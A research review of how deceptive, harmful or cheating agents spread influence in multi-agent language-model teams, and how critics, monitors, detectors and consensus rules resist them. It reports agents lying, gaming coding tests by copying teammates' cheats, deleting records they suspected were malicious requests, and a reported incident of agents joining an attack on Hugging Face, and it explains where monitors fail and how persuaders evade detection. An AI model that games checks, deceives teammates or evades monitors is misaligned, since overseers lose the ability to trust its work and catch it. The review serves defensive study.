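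When one agent lied in groups running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, at least three of the other four agents named the right location in 14.2% of runs, compared with 72.5% when everyone was honest. In about half of the deceived groups' failures, a majority named the false location. In the rest, the agents reached no majority or said they didn't know.

About 85% of the gap between honest and deceived groups had appeared by the time the agents had read one another's reports, before any discussion. Three rounds of discussion then raised the share of correct majorities by 11 points in the honest groups. In the deceived groups, discussion mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the false location, which rose by 16 points.

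The other witness's true report was still available. The three agents who hadn't seen the final location mentioned both reports about equally often, but by the last round they endorsed the false one in 71% of their statements and the true one in 25%. They also passed the false report through longer chains, with agents citing other agents who had cited it.

Yan and colleagues conclude that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony. The form of the lies may explain part of this. In a third of the stories, the liar said the object had moved again after its real last move. An honest witness who had already left couldn't contradict that, and both reports could be true, so it was reasonable for the others to accept the later one. In tests with GPT-5.5, this kind of lie did the most damage.

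Yan and colleagues then had the GPT-5.5 liar leave before the discussion. When it left without giving a report, the other four agents found the right location in 78% of runs, so they could manage without its evidence. When it gave its false report before leaving, they succeeded in only 31%, and outcomes were similar when it stayed to argue. Staying mainly helped the false report reach more agents.

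Adding observers who had seen none of the moves made groups more cautious but no better at finding the truth. Three observers who only read the discussion reached a correct majority about as often as the participants (32 runs versus 31) and a false one much less often (18 versus 51). When observers joined in, false majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. Observers would help most where a wrong decision does more harm than no decision.

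### Influence passed on by other agents

An agent that repeats a persuader's claim can influence others even if nobody has told it to persuade. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measures this in 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. In every simulation one persuader promoted a policy statement, and in half of them a second persuader opposed it. Because the statements were about policy, the results show changes of opinion rather than errors of fact.

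After each round, the researchers scored every agent's support for the statement from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers. They then estimated how much an agent's support changed with each post it read directly from a persuader, and with each post that reached it through an agent already on that persuader's side.

When two persuaders competed, reading one of them directly about 50 times over ten rounds was associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 towards that persuader. Posts relayed by other agents had a smaller total effect. Those from the opposing persuader accounted for a shift of 0.015 to 0.053, which was statistically significant with all four models, while the effect of those from the supporting persuader was significant with only two. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each relayed post from the opposing persuader had about as much effect as one read directly.

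With a single persuader, agents generally moved towards its position. But the number of its posts an agent had read, directly or through others, didn't consistently predict how far the agent moved. The researchers also didn't assign exposure at random, so even the clearer results are associations and may not show that the posts caused the change.

Agents rarely said that their opinions had changed. They announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and a softer position in 12.4%, although 94% of the messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had used earlier. A reader who saw only the messages would therefore miss many of the shifts, and would need a record of what each agent had read to trace the shifts to their source.

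## How one agent leads a team into harmful actions

When the agents in a team can send emails, move money or delete files, a persuasive agent can cause harm without the team agreeing on anything. It needs to persuade only one agent that has the right tool, or none if it has the tool itself. To make a group that only answers questions give a wrong answer, it would have to persuade enough of the members, or the one that decides.

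This reverses the effect of adding members. Suppose a persuader asks five colleagues to do something harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of complying. If the action needed three votes out of five, it would go ahead about 1% of the time. If any one of them can carry it out alone, the chance is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

With ten colleagues it rises to 65%.

A persuader can also change what the team treats as normal. Agents that see a teammate break a rule without consequences may start breaking it too, even if nobody asks them to.

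### Agents with harmful personalities

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such teams, gave agents descriptions of harmful personalities and set their teams both ordinary tasks, such as writing code, and dangerous ones. Its process danger rate is the share of tasks on which any agent produced something dangerous at any point. Its joint danger rate is the share on which every agent did so in the same round. A language model judged what counted as dangerous.

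The table shows both rates for ordinary tasks in four systems running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The joint rate is from the last round. The attack came through either the user's request alone or both the request and the agents' role descriptions.

| System | No attack: process / joint | Request only: process / joint | Request and roles: process / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 6% / 0% | 95% / 3% | 98% / 28% |
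| AutoGen | 2% / 0% | 99.5% / 20% | 100% / 41% |
| MetaGPT | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 57% / 2% |
| AutoGPT | 0% / 0% | 94% / 60% | 95% / 67% |

Attacking Camel through the user's request comes closest to testing whether one agent can persuade the others, because the two agents that did the work never read the attack. Something dangerous appeared in nearly every task, but all the agents joined in on only 3% of tasks. In AutoGen, every agent read the user's request, so a high rate of all agents joining in doesn't show that one agent led the others.

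The joint danger rate usually fell as the agents kept talking. When the attack on AutoGen used both routes, the rate dropped from 51% in the first round to 41% in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dangerous material building up in the conversation eventually triggered the models' safety training. But when they ran AutoGen on Vicuna-13B, an open model, the rate rose from 77% to 90%.

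They also report that larger open models were more dangerous because they played the assigned personality more faithfully. On ordinary tasks, the process danger rate was 35% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 93% for the largest, but on dangerous tasks their rates were about equal (68% and 65%).

Two defensive agents reduced the harm. A "police" agent criticised dangerous output, which cut the joint danger rate on ordinary tasks from 45% to 15% but left the process danger rate at 100%. With the "doctor" agent, each agent answered a personality questionnaire before starting work, and the doctor rewrote the role description of any agent that scored badly. This cut the joint rate to zero and the process rate to 22%. The doctor can only fix an agent's written instructions, so it would probably do little about a model that an attacker had altered internally.

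### Rank and order

The harm one corrupted agent can do depends on its role. ChatDev is a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive and programmer. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) corrupted the agent in one role at a time and sent the company harmful requests.

| Corrupted post | Request not refused | Fully harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 81% | 21% |
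| Chief executive | 75% | 17% |
| Chief technology officer | 68% | 18% |
| Programmer | 7% | 1% |
| Reviewer | 0% | 0% |

Tian and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rank, since senior agents direct junior ones. But ChatDev's agents also work in a fixed order, so if the first ones refuse a request, the work stops before it reaches a corrupted reviewer. The experiment can't separate the effects of rank and order, but either would be a reason to protect whichever agents set the team's plan.

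Larger teams also seemed more dangerous. GPT-3.5 gave a fully harmful response 15% of the time alone, 29% in a two-agent system, 32% with five agents and 40% with seven. But these systems differ in much more than size, and the attack changed the instructions for the whole system, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far one bad member's influence spreads.

### Influence in both directions

Harmless agents can also improve harmful ones. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) had pairs of agents debate how to answer requests that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The agents had two chances to revise their replies. A classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive.

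| Pair | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| with harmless Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Harmful text-curie-001 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| with harmless GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Harmful text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| with neutral text-davinci-003 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The neutral agent, which was not told to be harmful or harmless, became as offensive as its partner had been at the start. Agents told to be harmless resisted much better, and their partners improved.

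Some of that improvement would have happened without the harmless agent. When Chern and colleagues asked the harmful Llama agent to reconsider its answers alone, its score for offensive language fell from 0.62 to 0.53, about half as much as when it was paired with the harmless agent. These models are old, and offensive language is only loosely related to harmful action.

### Teams with tools

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested teams of four agents with simulated tools for work in education, finance, healthcare, law or news. The researchers checked whether agents used the tools to do harm, and also had a model judge the record of each run.

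In 50 of the test cases, one agent had malicious instructions and the other three were honest. The attack succeeded 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and how the team was organised. On average across ten models, the team's organisation made little difference. The attack succeeded 44% of the time when a central orchestrator assigned the work, and 47% of the time both when agents took fixed turns and when they chose who went next.

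No model's team refused in more than 8% of these attacks. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the agents started the harmful task but didn't finish it. In one run, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, and then deleted the records.

Attacks by colluding agents succeeded less often, usually in 2% to 16% of cases. Kavathekar and colleagues found several runs in which one colluder completed its part and the other failed, which lowered the score. The lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that a second attacker weakens the first.

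The single-agent figures of 20% to 70% also don't measure persuasion alone, because a compromised agent could sabotage the work without influencing any other agent. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen3, which is much less capable than that of late 2026.

### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Newer experiments concern a subtler kind of misbehaviour called reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check without doing the work the check is supposed to measure. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

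Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated on programming tests. They then showed other models some of the resulting programs, written for different tasks, as examples. They counted a new program as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed a weak test and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often models cheated after reading programs by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

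| Reader | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.4% |

A small model thus led much stronger ones to cheat without sending them any persuasive messages. How often the other models copied a cheat depended heavily on its form. The Qwen model's tricks looked like ordinary test settings that a programmer might reuse. A Gemma model's tricks looked out of place, and no model that read them copied them more than about 19% of the time after ten examples. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean either that a model was unwilling to use the trick or that it didn't understand it.

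The cheating could continue after the original cheater had left. In one test, each agent read programs by the agent before it, and only the first agent saw the cheater's work. Honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats on easier tasks, but several models kept cheating down the chain on hard ones. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one type of cheat became more common, and the agents justified it in their code more often and more persuasively.

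### One accepted cheat

The largest study of this kind, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), includes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

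Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave each team a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

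Those two groups may have differed in other ways, since teams in which nobody cheated may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. In a controlled version, Vaid planted the record and varied the number of accepted cheats. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. The same change took gpt-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%, while the rate among gpt-5.6-terra agents rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

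The 44% starting point is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because a sentence in the team instructions says that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else cheat. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence also explains how cheating began in the live teams, where a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

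An agent that sees a cheat marked as accepted learns a method that works and learns that the system allows it. Saying that the cheat was accepted had a large effect by itself, so permission matters. Whether the cheat came from a teammate mattered less. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Vaid compares the spread to people following a group's norms, but most of it may not depend on a group.

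### Rejecting the cheat

Vaid showed agents the same cheating code with different labels, and most copied it even when the record said it had been rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid didn't test removing rejected cheats from the record, which would withhold the method from later agents as well as the approval.

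Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. This effect lasted mainly within a single conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Example and argument

The cheater's arguments did not increase cheating beyond the effect of its example. In one experiment, agents saw an unlabelled cheat in the record and could also read a team chat. When the cheater recommended its approach in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. This differs from debates about wrong answers, where Ju, Sun and colleagues' trained persuader did much more damage by writing better arguments. The cheater's code worked, so it did not need the kind of defence that makes a false answer look true in a debate.

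Honest agents could reduce cheating through chat. A message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating to 18 of 84, possibly because it told agents something they couldn't learn from the code. But timing also mattered, as 82% of agents who had been warned copied a cheat that the system had already accepted, compared with 20% for an unlabelled cheat.

These experiments don't support a simple ranking of developers. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied cheats and GPT-5.5 almost never did, whereas in Vaid's tests the OpenAI models cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The two studies used different models, tricks and instructions. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a permitted way to report the problem, which may have made it easier for a cautious model to refuse.

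### From one cheater to a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The record had no labels. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

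The planted cheater can't have caused all of this. It had only six neighbours, but the first agents to cheat numbered about 21 (11% of the remaining 191), so most of them had never seen its code. They may have been reacting to honest failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. An impossible task can therefore push agents towards cheating before any of them has cheated.

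The amount of cheating also depended heavily on the problem. The networks worked on two problems, and none of the 3,055 submissions for the second was a cheat, despite the planted agent. All of the experiments used programming tasks with a faulty test, so they don't show how readily agents would copy another agent that leaked data or misused money.

### Recruiting and drift in a real incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that some agents assigned work and pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks, but most of those that joined seem not to have needed recruiting. An AI analysis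 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted to learn how the test would score them.

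## Critics, monitors and warnings

Developers can try to stop a misleading agent without changing how the group votes, either by adding a watcher that looks for bad messages or agents, or by telling the agents to be more careful. The table lists the main options.

| Defence | What it reads | What it can do | How a persuader can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to challenge others | The messages each agent already receives | Object and ask for a correction | Answer the objection convincingly |
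| Inspector | Every message before delivery | Correct or withhold it | Make the error look right |
| Transcript monitor | The whole conversation | Name a suspect | Argue as an honest agent would |
| Graph detector | Messages and who sent them to whom | Cut a suspect's links | Write messages that resemble the others' |
| Warning | Nothing | Make agents more sceptical | Seem trustworthy, or accuse someone else |

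### Checking messages as they pass

Huang and colleagues tested the first two defences in teams with one faulty agent. Chains were the least resilient teams, and their scores fell even further with a stronger model. When one agent was instructed to make subtle mistakes, average scores with GPT-3.5 fell from 56 to 38 in chains, from 54 to 44 in flat teams and from 53 to 47 in hierarchies. With GPT-4o, which followed those instructions more reliably, scores fell from 67 to 30 in chains, from 68 to 57 in flat teams and from 68 to 61 in hierarchies. The top agent in these hierarchies already acts as a kind of critic.

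The researchers then added the defences to Self-collaboration, a chain of three GPT-3.5 agents that analyse a programming problem, write the code and test it. In the challenge instruction, they told every agent to question the others' work. The inspector, modelled on PsySafe's police agent, was an extra agent that intercepted and corrected all messages. The table shows the percentage of the 164 problems that the team solved.

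| Faulty agent | No defence | Challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Instructed to make mistakes | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into its messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the defences recovered 96% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from inserted mistakes. Either one alone recovered at least three-quarters of the loss, and neither lowered a healthy team's score by more than about three problems.

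These results probably overstate the protection against a persuader, because the faulty agent made mistakes but had no instructions to defend them. A false comment may be enough to get a mistake accepted. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent pointed out a bug in line 6 of a program. The faulty agent sent back the code with the same bug and a comment saying it was corrected, and the first agent replied that the code looked good. Comments like this misled all six of the systems Huang and colleagues studied.

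An inspector must also avoid stopping too many honest messages. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that an inspector running on Gemma 4 12B caught 83.8% of 500 synthetic attack messages and wrongly flagged 11.4% of 500 harmless ones. A debate with four agents and three rounds has 12 messages. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in an honest debate would be

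$$1 - (1 - 0.114)^{12} \approx 0.77$$

Combining several detectors so that any one of them could flag a message raised the false-alarm rate to 16.8% without improving overall performance. One of the detectors checked for suspicious behaviour over several turns, but it couldn't distinguish legitimate repetition from an attacker's probing. That would be a serious weakness in a debate, where honest agents often restate their answers.

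False alarms can do little harm if the response to them is mild. In *To trust or not to trust* (2025), a filter based on a model's attention flagged 7.3% of clean inputs on maths problems and 6.4% on programming problems, but accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than 2%.

Catching a bad message doesn't help much if the other agents can still read it. In Vaid's experiments, many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected but left in the record.

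### Reading the finished debate

Ju, Sun and colleagues used a monitor that read each debate after it finished. They gave it every argument and answer, but not the correct answer or the insider's target. They told it that one agent might be an adversary, that all four might be honest, and that being wrong or changing an answer was not proof of manipulation. The monitor then named one agent or none.

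The monitor identified the most harmful persuader, the trained insider, in only 13% of debates and the least harmful, ToMAP, in 60%. It identified P-RL in 59%, a persuader trained on preference pairs in 40%, and two that chose among drafts in 27% and 30%. Successful persuasion may itself hide a persuader, because an agent no longer stands out once most of the group has adopted its answer. The monitor also ran on the same model as the honest agents, so the arguments that convinced them may have convinced it too.

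In debates with no attacker, the monitor still accused someone 20.5% of the time. Let π be the share of debates that contain an insider, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of accusations that are correct is then at most

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 10 debates in 1,000 contained the trained insider, the monitor would catch it in about one of them and accuse an honest agent in about 203 of the other 990. Fewer than one accusation in 150 would be correct. Even if half of all debates contained the insider, at most 39% of accusations would be correct. The true figures would be lower, because this calculation leaves out honest agents accused in debates that contain an insider.

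Removing every suspect would therefore mostly remove honest agents. In a group with a persuader, expelling one of three honest agents also raises the persuader's share of the votes from a quarter to a third. An operator could instead count accusations over many debates. If the monitor spread its false alarms evenly, each honest agent would receive about five accusations in 100 clean debates, while the persuader would receive about 13 in 100 attacked debates. This works only if the agents keep the same identities across debates, and the group would suffer the damage while the operator gathered the counts.

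A better monitor might do much better. This one was a 9-billion-parameter model that gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first.

But a transcript may not show, even to a capable reader, how far a false claim has spread. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents held discussions that included up to three attackers. Agents that gave the false answer in private hedged on it or ignored it in 58% of their public turns. Those that still gave the true answer in private endorsed the false claim in only 2.3% of theirs. A public endorsement is therefore good evidence that an agent has changed its mind, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it hasn't. An operator would learn more by also asking each agent for its answer privately.

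### Detectors that compare agents

A graph detector uses numerical summaries of the agents' messages and a map of who sent them to whom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained one on conversations with labelled attackers. After each round, a neural network combines each agent's messages with those of the agents it hears from and estimates the probability that an attack has compromised that agent. The system then cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents so that other agents no longer receive their messages.

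The defence mainly stops an error from spreading. In chains of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate started at 29%. It rose to 46% after three rounds without the defence and ended at 27.5% with it.

Labelled attacks are hard to obtain, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained a detector only on normal conversations. They added random noise to some of the message summaries and trained the detector to separate these from the untouched ones. In use, it gives each of N agents a suspicion score

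$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{similarity}(i,j)$$

The agent least like the rest of the group gets the highest score. The table compares the two detectors' AUC on groups running on GPT-4o-mini. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest agent, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover four communication graphs.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
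|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions, common-sense questions | 99–100% | 75–86% |
| Hostile instructions, general knowledge | 99% | 84–86% |
| Hostile instructions, grade-school maths | 98–99% | 60–76% |
| Misuse of tools | 98–100% | 80–94% |
| False memories, poisoned records | 99–100% | 77–89% |
| False memories, common-sense questions | 94–96% | 73–76% |

G-Safeguard's near-perfect scores depend on training it with the same kind of attack it is tested on. When Miao and colleagues trained it only on hostile instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUC fell to 60–64%, compared with 73–79% for BlindGuard. BlindGuard did worst on maths, perhaps because wrong calculations read much like right ones.

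The AUC doesn't show how many honest agents a detector would accuse. Every test group contained three attackers, and the detectors flagged exactly three agents in each. In a group with no attackers, the same rule would cut off three honest agents. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent that scored above a fixed threshold. This protected groups about as well in five of eight comparisons and less well in three, but all of these groups contained attackers too.

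BlindGuard's method can also rate honest agents as more suspicious than the persuader. Suppose that two messages have a similarity of 0.9 if they support the same answer and 0.5 if they support different ones. In a group of five where only the persuader supports its answer, its messages have an average similarity of 0.5 to the others', while each honest agent's average is 0.8. Once the persuader wins over two agents, all three average 0.7 and the two remaining honest agents average 0.6, so the detector rates those two as more suspicious.

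Miao and colleagues recommend running the detector straight after the first answers, which would catch many persuaders before this happens. But at that point, an honest agent that is the only one with the right answer looks just as unusual. An outsider built on a different model might too, although such an agent was a valuable protection in Nilayam and colleagues' debates. Several other detectors, described in *SAIGuard* (2026), have the same weakness because they look for agents whose messages differ from their neighbours'.

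A persuader could try to avoid detection by imitating honest agents. Miao and colleagues tested a simple version, in which attackers saw the correct answer and copied its style of reasoning while defending a wrong one. The BlindGuard detector's AUC stayed at 76–84%, so this much imitation wasn't enough. They didn't test a persuader trained against the detector.

Someone reviewing an accusation would also need to know the reason for it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a detector that scores individual words by how much they contributed to the accusation. These scores could help a reviewer restore an honest agent that the system had cut off for an unusual but correct answer.

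### Warning the agents

A warning is the easiest of these defences to add, since it takes only a sentence or two in the agents' instructions. Amayuelas and colleagues warned honest agents in TruthfulQA debates that an adversary might try to persuade them. Accuracy generally rose and agreement with the adversary generally fell, but not for all five models, and the researchers concluded that a simple warning was not enough.

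Later results vary just as much. Warnings considerably helped the leader in Wiesmeier et al. and the debaters in Becker et al. But in Yu et al., a reminder to judge independently did little for the agents, which knew nothing about the invented products. Warnings seem to help most when an agent can work out the answer for itself.

General suspicion makes agents ignore good arguments as well as bad ones. The listener described earlier gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives up 70% of its wrong answers after true arguments, and gives up 20% of its right answers after false ones. If a warning halved both rates, the listener would end with 54 right answers instead of 48 after false arguments, and 74 instead of 88 after true ones. That is a gain of 6 and a loss of 14, so the warning helps overall only if more than 70% of the arguments are false.

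Real warnings may be more selective than this. For example, Becker and colleagues' warning did not measurably harm agents that had read a true passage.

### Persuading or compromising the critic

A persuader can try to win over a critic like any other agent. Showing the critic only the question and the claim, without the conversation, can make this harder. The critic then sees no majority to follow, no repetition and no assurance that everyone agrees. Huang and colleagues' bug example, where the team found the error when the code had no comments, offers a little support for this. A coding team could remove comments before a review, but this might also remove useful explanations.

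A critic that doesn't see the conversation is much like an extra agent that answers the question separately, and it has the same limits. If it runs on the same model as the rest of the group, it may make the same mistake. It also can't judge a claim about something only one agent saw unless it is given the evidence, which a persuader may be able to choose or invent.

An attacker could also take over the critic. Huang and colleagues tested this on maths problems in AgentVerse, where one agent plans, another solves and a third criticises. Accuracy was 28% with no faulty agent and 20% when they inserted errors into the solver's messages. It fell to 14% when they corrupted the critic's messages too. The drop from 20% to 14% is only three of the 50 problems, so it is weak evidence of how much a corrupted critic adds to the harm.

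The more a critic is allowed to do, the more damage an attacker could cause by taking it over. If the critic can rewrite every message, the attacker would control what the whole team reads. Letting the critic only attach objections would limit that damage, but the other agents would then have to choose between the objection and the persuader's reply.

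## Weighting by trust and agreement despite dishonest members

A group can limit the damage a persuader does without identifying the persuader. The group keeps every member and combines their messages by a rule that still works when a few members are dishonest. Engineers developed such rules for computer systems whose parts may fail unpredictably, and researchers have begun applying them to groups of models.

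### What the classical guarantee covers

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, present the problem as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The generals communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the others, the lieutenants, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
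2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, and lieutenant B tells A that the commander ordered a retreat. Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A can't tell which. A must obey a loyal commander, and the commander may be loyal, so A has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor and did order B to retreat, B has to retreat for the same reason. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things.

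Lamport and colleagues prove that a group of N members can withstand B traitors only if

$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

Four members can therefore withstand one traitor, and seven can withstand two. In a group of four, each of the three lieutenants passes on the commander's order to the other two and then obeys the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions. If the commander sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and make the same choice.

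The bound exists because a traitor can tell different members different things. When the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, a commander who sends two different orders can be caught, and the problem becomes solvable with any number of traitors. In a typical debate between models, software delivers the same message to every agent, so the persuader can't send conflicting messages either. It harms the group by changing what the others believe, which the theorem doesn't cover.

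The guarantee also ensures only agreement, not truth. Lamport and colleagues deliberately don't define a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That doesn't hold for a question with a right answer. If honest agents are split between the right answer and a wrong one, the persuader's vote can make the group choose the wrong one. Lamport and colleagues similarly point out that if a faulty sensor gives a meaningless reading, their method only ensures that every processor uses the same reading.

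In the Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals follow the procedure whatever the traitors tell them, whereas honest agents can be persuaded to change sides. A group of seven agents should withstand two dishonest ones, but if a single persuader wins over two honest agents, three will be arguing for the wrong answer.

### Getting models to agree on a number

Models often struggle to reach even simple agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained it and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

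With no attackers, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B groups and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B groups. It was lower in larger groups, falling from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

Warning agents about possible attackers made it harder for them to agree in groups that had no attackers. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded 59.1% of the time when their instructions said that some agents might be malicious, compared with 75.4% when the instructions said that everyone was honest. The warned groups also took about twice as long. The comparison probably overstates the effect of a warning, because the other groups were assured of everyone's honesty rather than just not warned.

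Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate, almost always because the game ran out of time. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result. But the attackers had instructions to prevent agreement and no number of their own to promote, so stalling the game achieved their goal. They could also vote against stopping. When four attackers in a group of twelve voted to continue, the game could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. The experiment therefore shows that attackers can easily stall a group, but it is weak evidence that they couldn't steer the group toward a result they wanted.

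Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical filter would help agents agree despite attackers. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B tried to agree on a number while some attackers pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Under the classical bound, fifteen honest agents can withstand seven attackers, since the total of 22 equals 3 × 7 + 1. The models fell well short of that. In one set of trials, they agreed in seven of ten games with no attackers, one of ten with two attackers and three of ten with four. The bound guarantees only that some procedure works, and the models weren't following such a procedure.

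Before an agent reads a set of numbers, the filter removes the B lowest and the B highest. If B is 1, an agent that would have read 1, 19, 20, 22, 23 and 49 reads only 19, 20, 22 and 23. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly every game, even when there were more attackers than the bound allows. The same trimming would remove the stubborn agent's opinion in Friedkin and Johnsen's equation.

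These attackers were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing numbers inside the honest agents' range could get past it. Even in games with no attackers, setting the filter to drop six numbers from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%, presumably because each agent had fewer and closer numbers to choose from.

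On a less connected graph, the agents already agreed in most games with up to four attackers, and the filter added little.

Most answers, such as Paris, Rome or Lyon, can't be sorted from lowest to highest, so a group needs a score to rank them by before it can trim any.

### Trusting the most confident agent

One possible score is the agent's self-reported confidence, the number it attaches to its own answer to say how sure it is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use it in a method called CP-WBFT, which has three steps:

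1. Each agent answers the question and reports its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
2. Each agent compares itself with the agents it can read and adopts the answer of one that is more confident.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

If A_r is the set of agents that support answer r after the second step, and C_i is agent i's confidence, the average for that answer is

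$$\bar{C}_r = \frac{1}{|A_r|}\sum_{i \in A_r} C_i$$

The number of supporters matters only if two answers have the same average.

In a second version of the method, a classifier uses each agent's internal activity while it answers to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate replaces the reported number.

Zheng and colleagues report that the method tolerates six malicious agents out of seven, while the classical limit for seven is two. But their malicious agents were weaker models that had not been instructed to deceive. In the version that uses agents' reported confidence, one GPT-4o-mini agent worked with six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong.

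Even on these questions, the supposedly malicious agents were often right. When every agent could read every other, 70% of the first answers to the maths questions were correct. That averages 4.9 correct agents out of seven, so even if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time. The group then chose the right answer on nine questions out of ten, which is not very impressive when most agents start out right.

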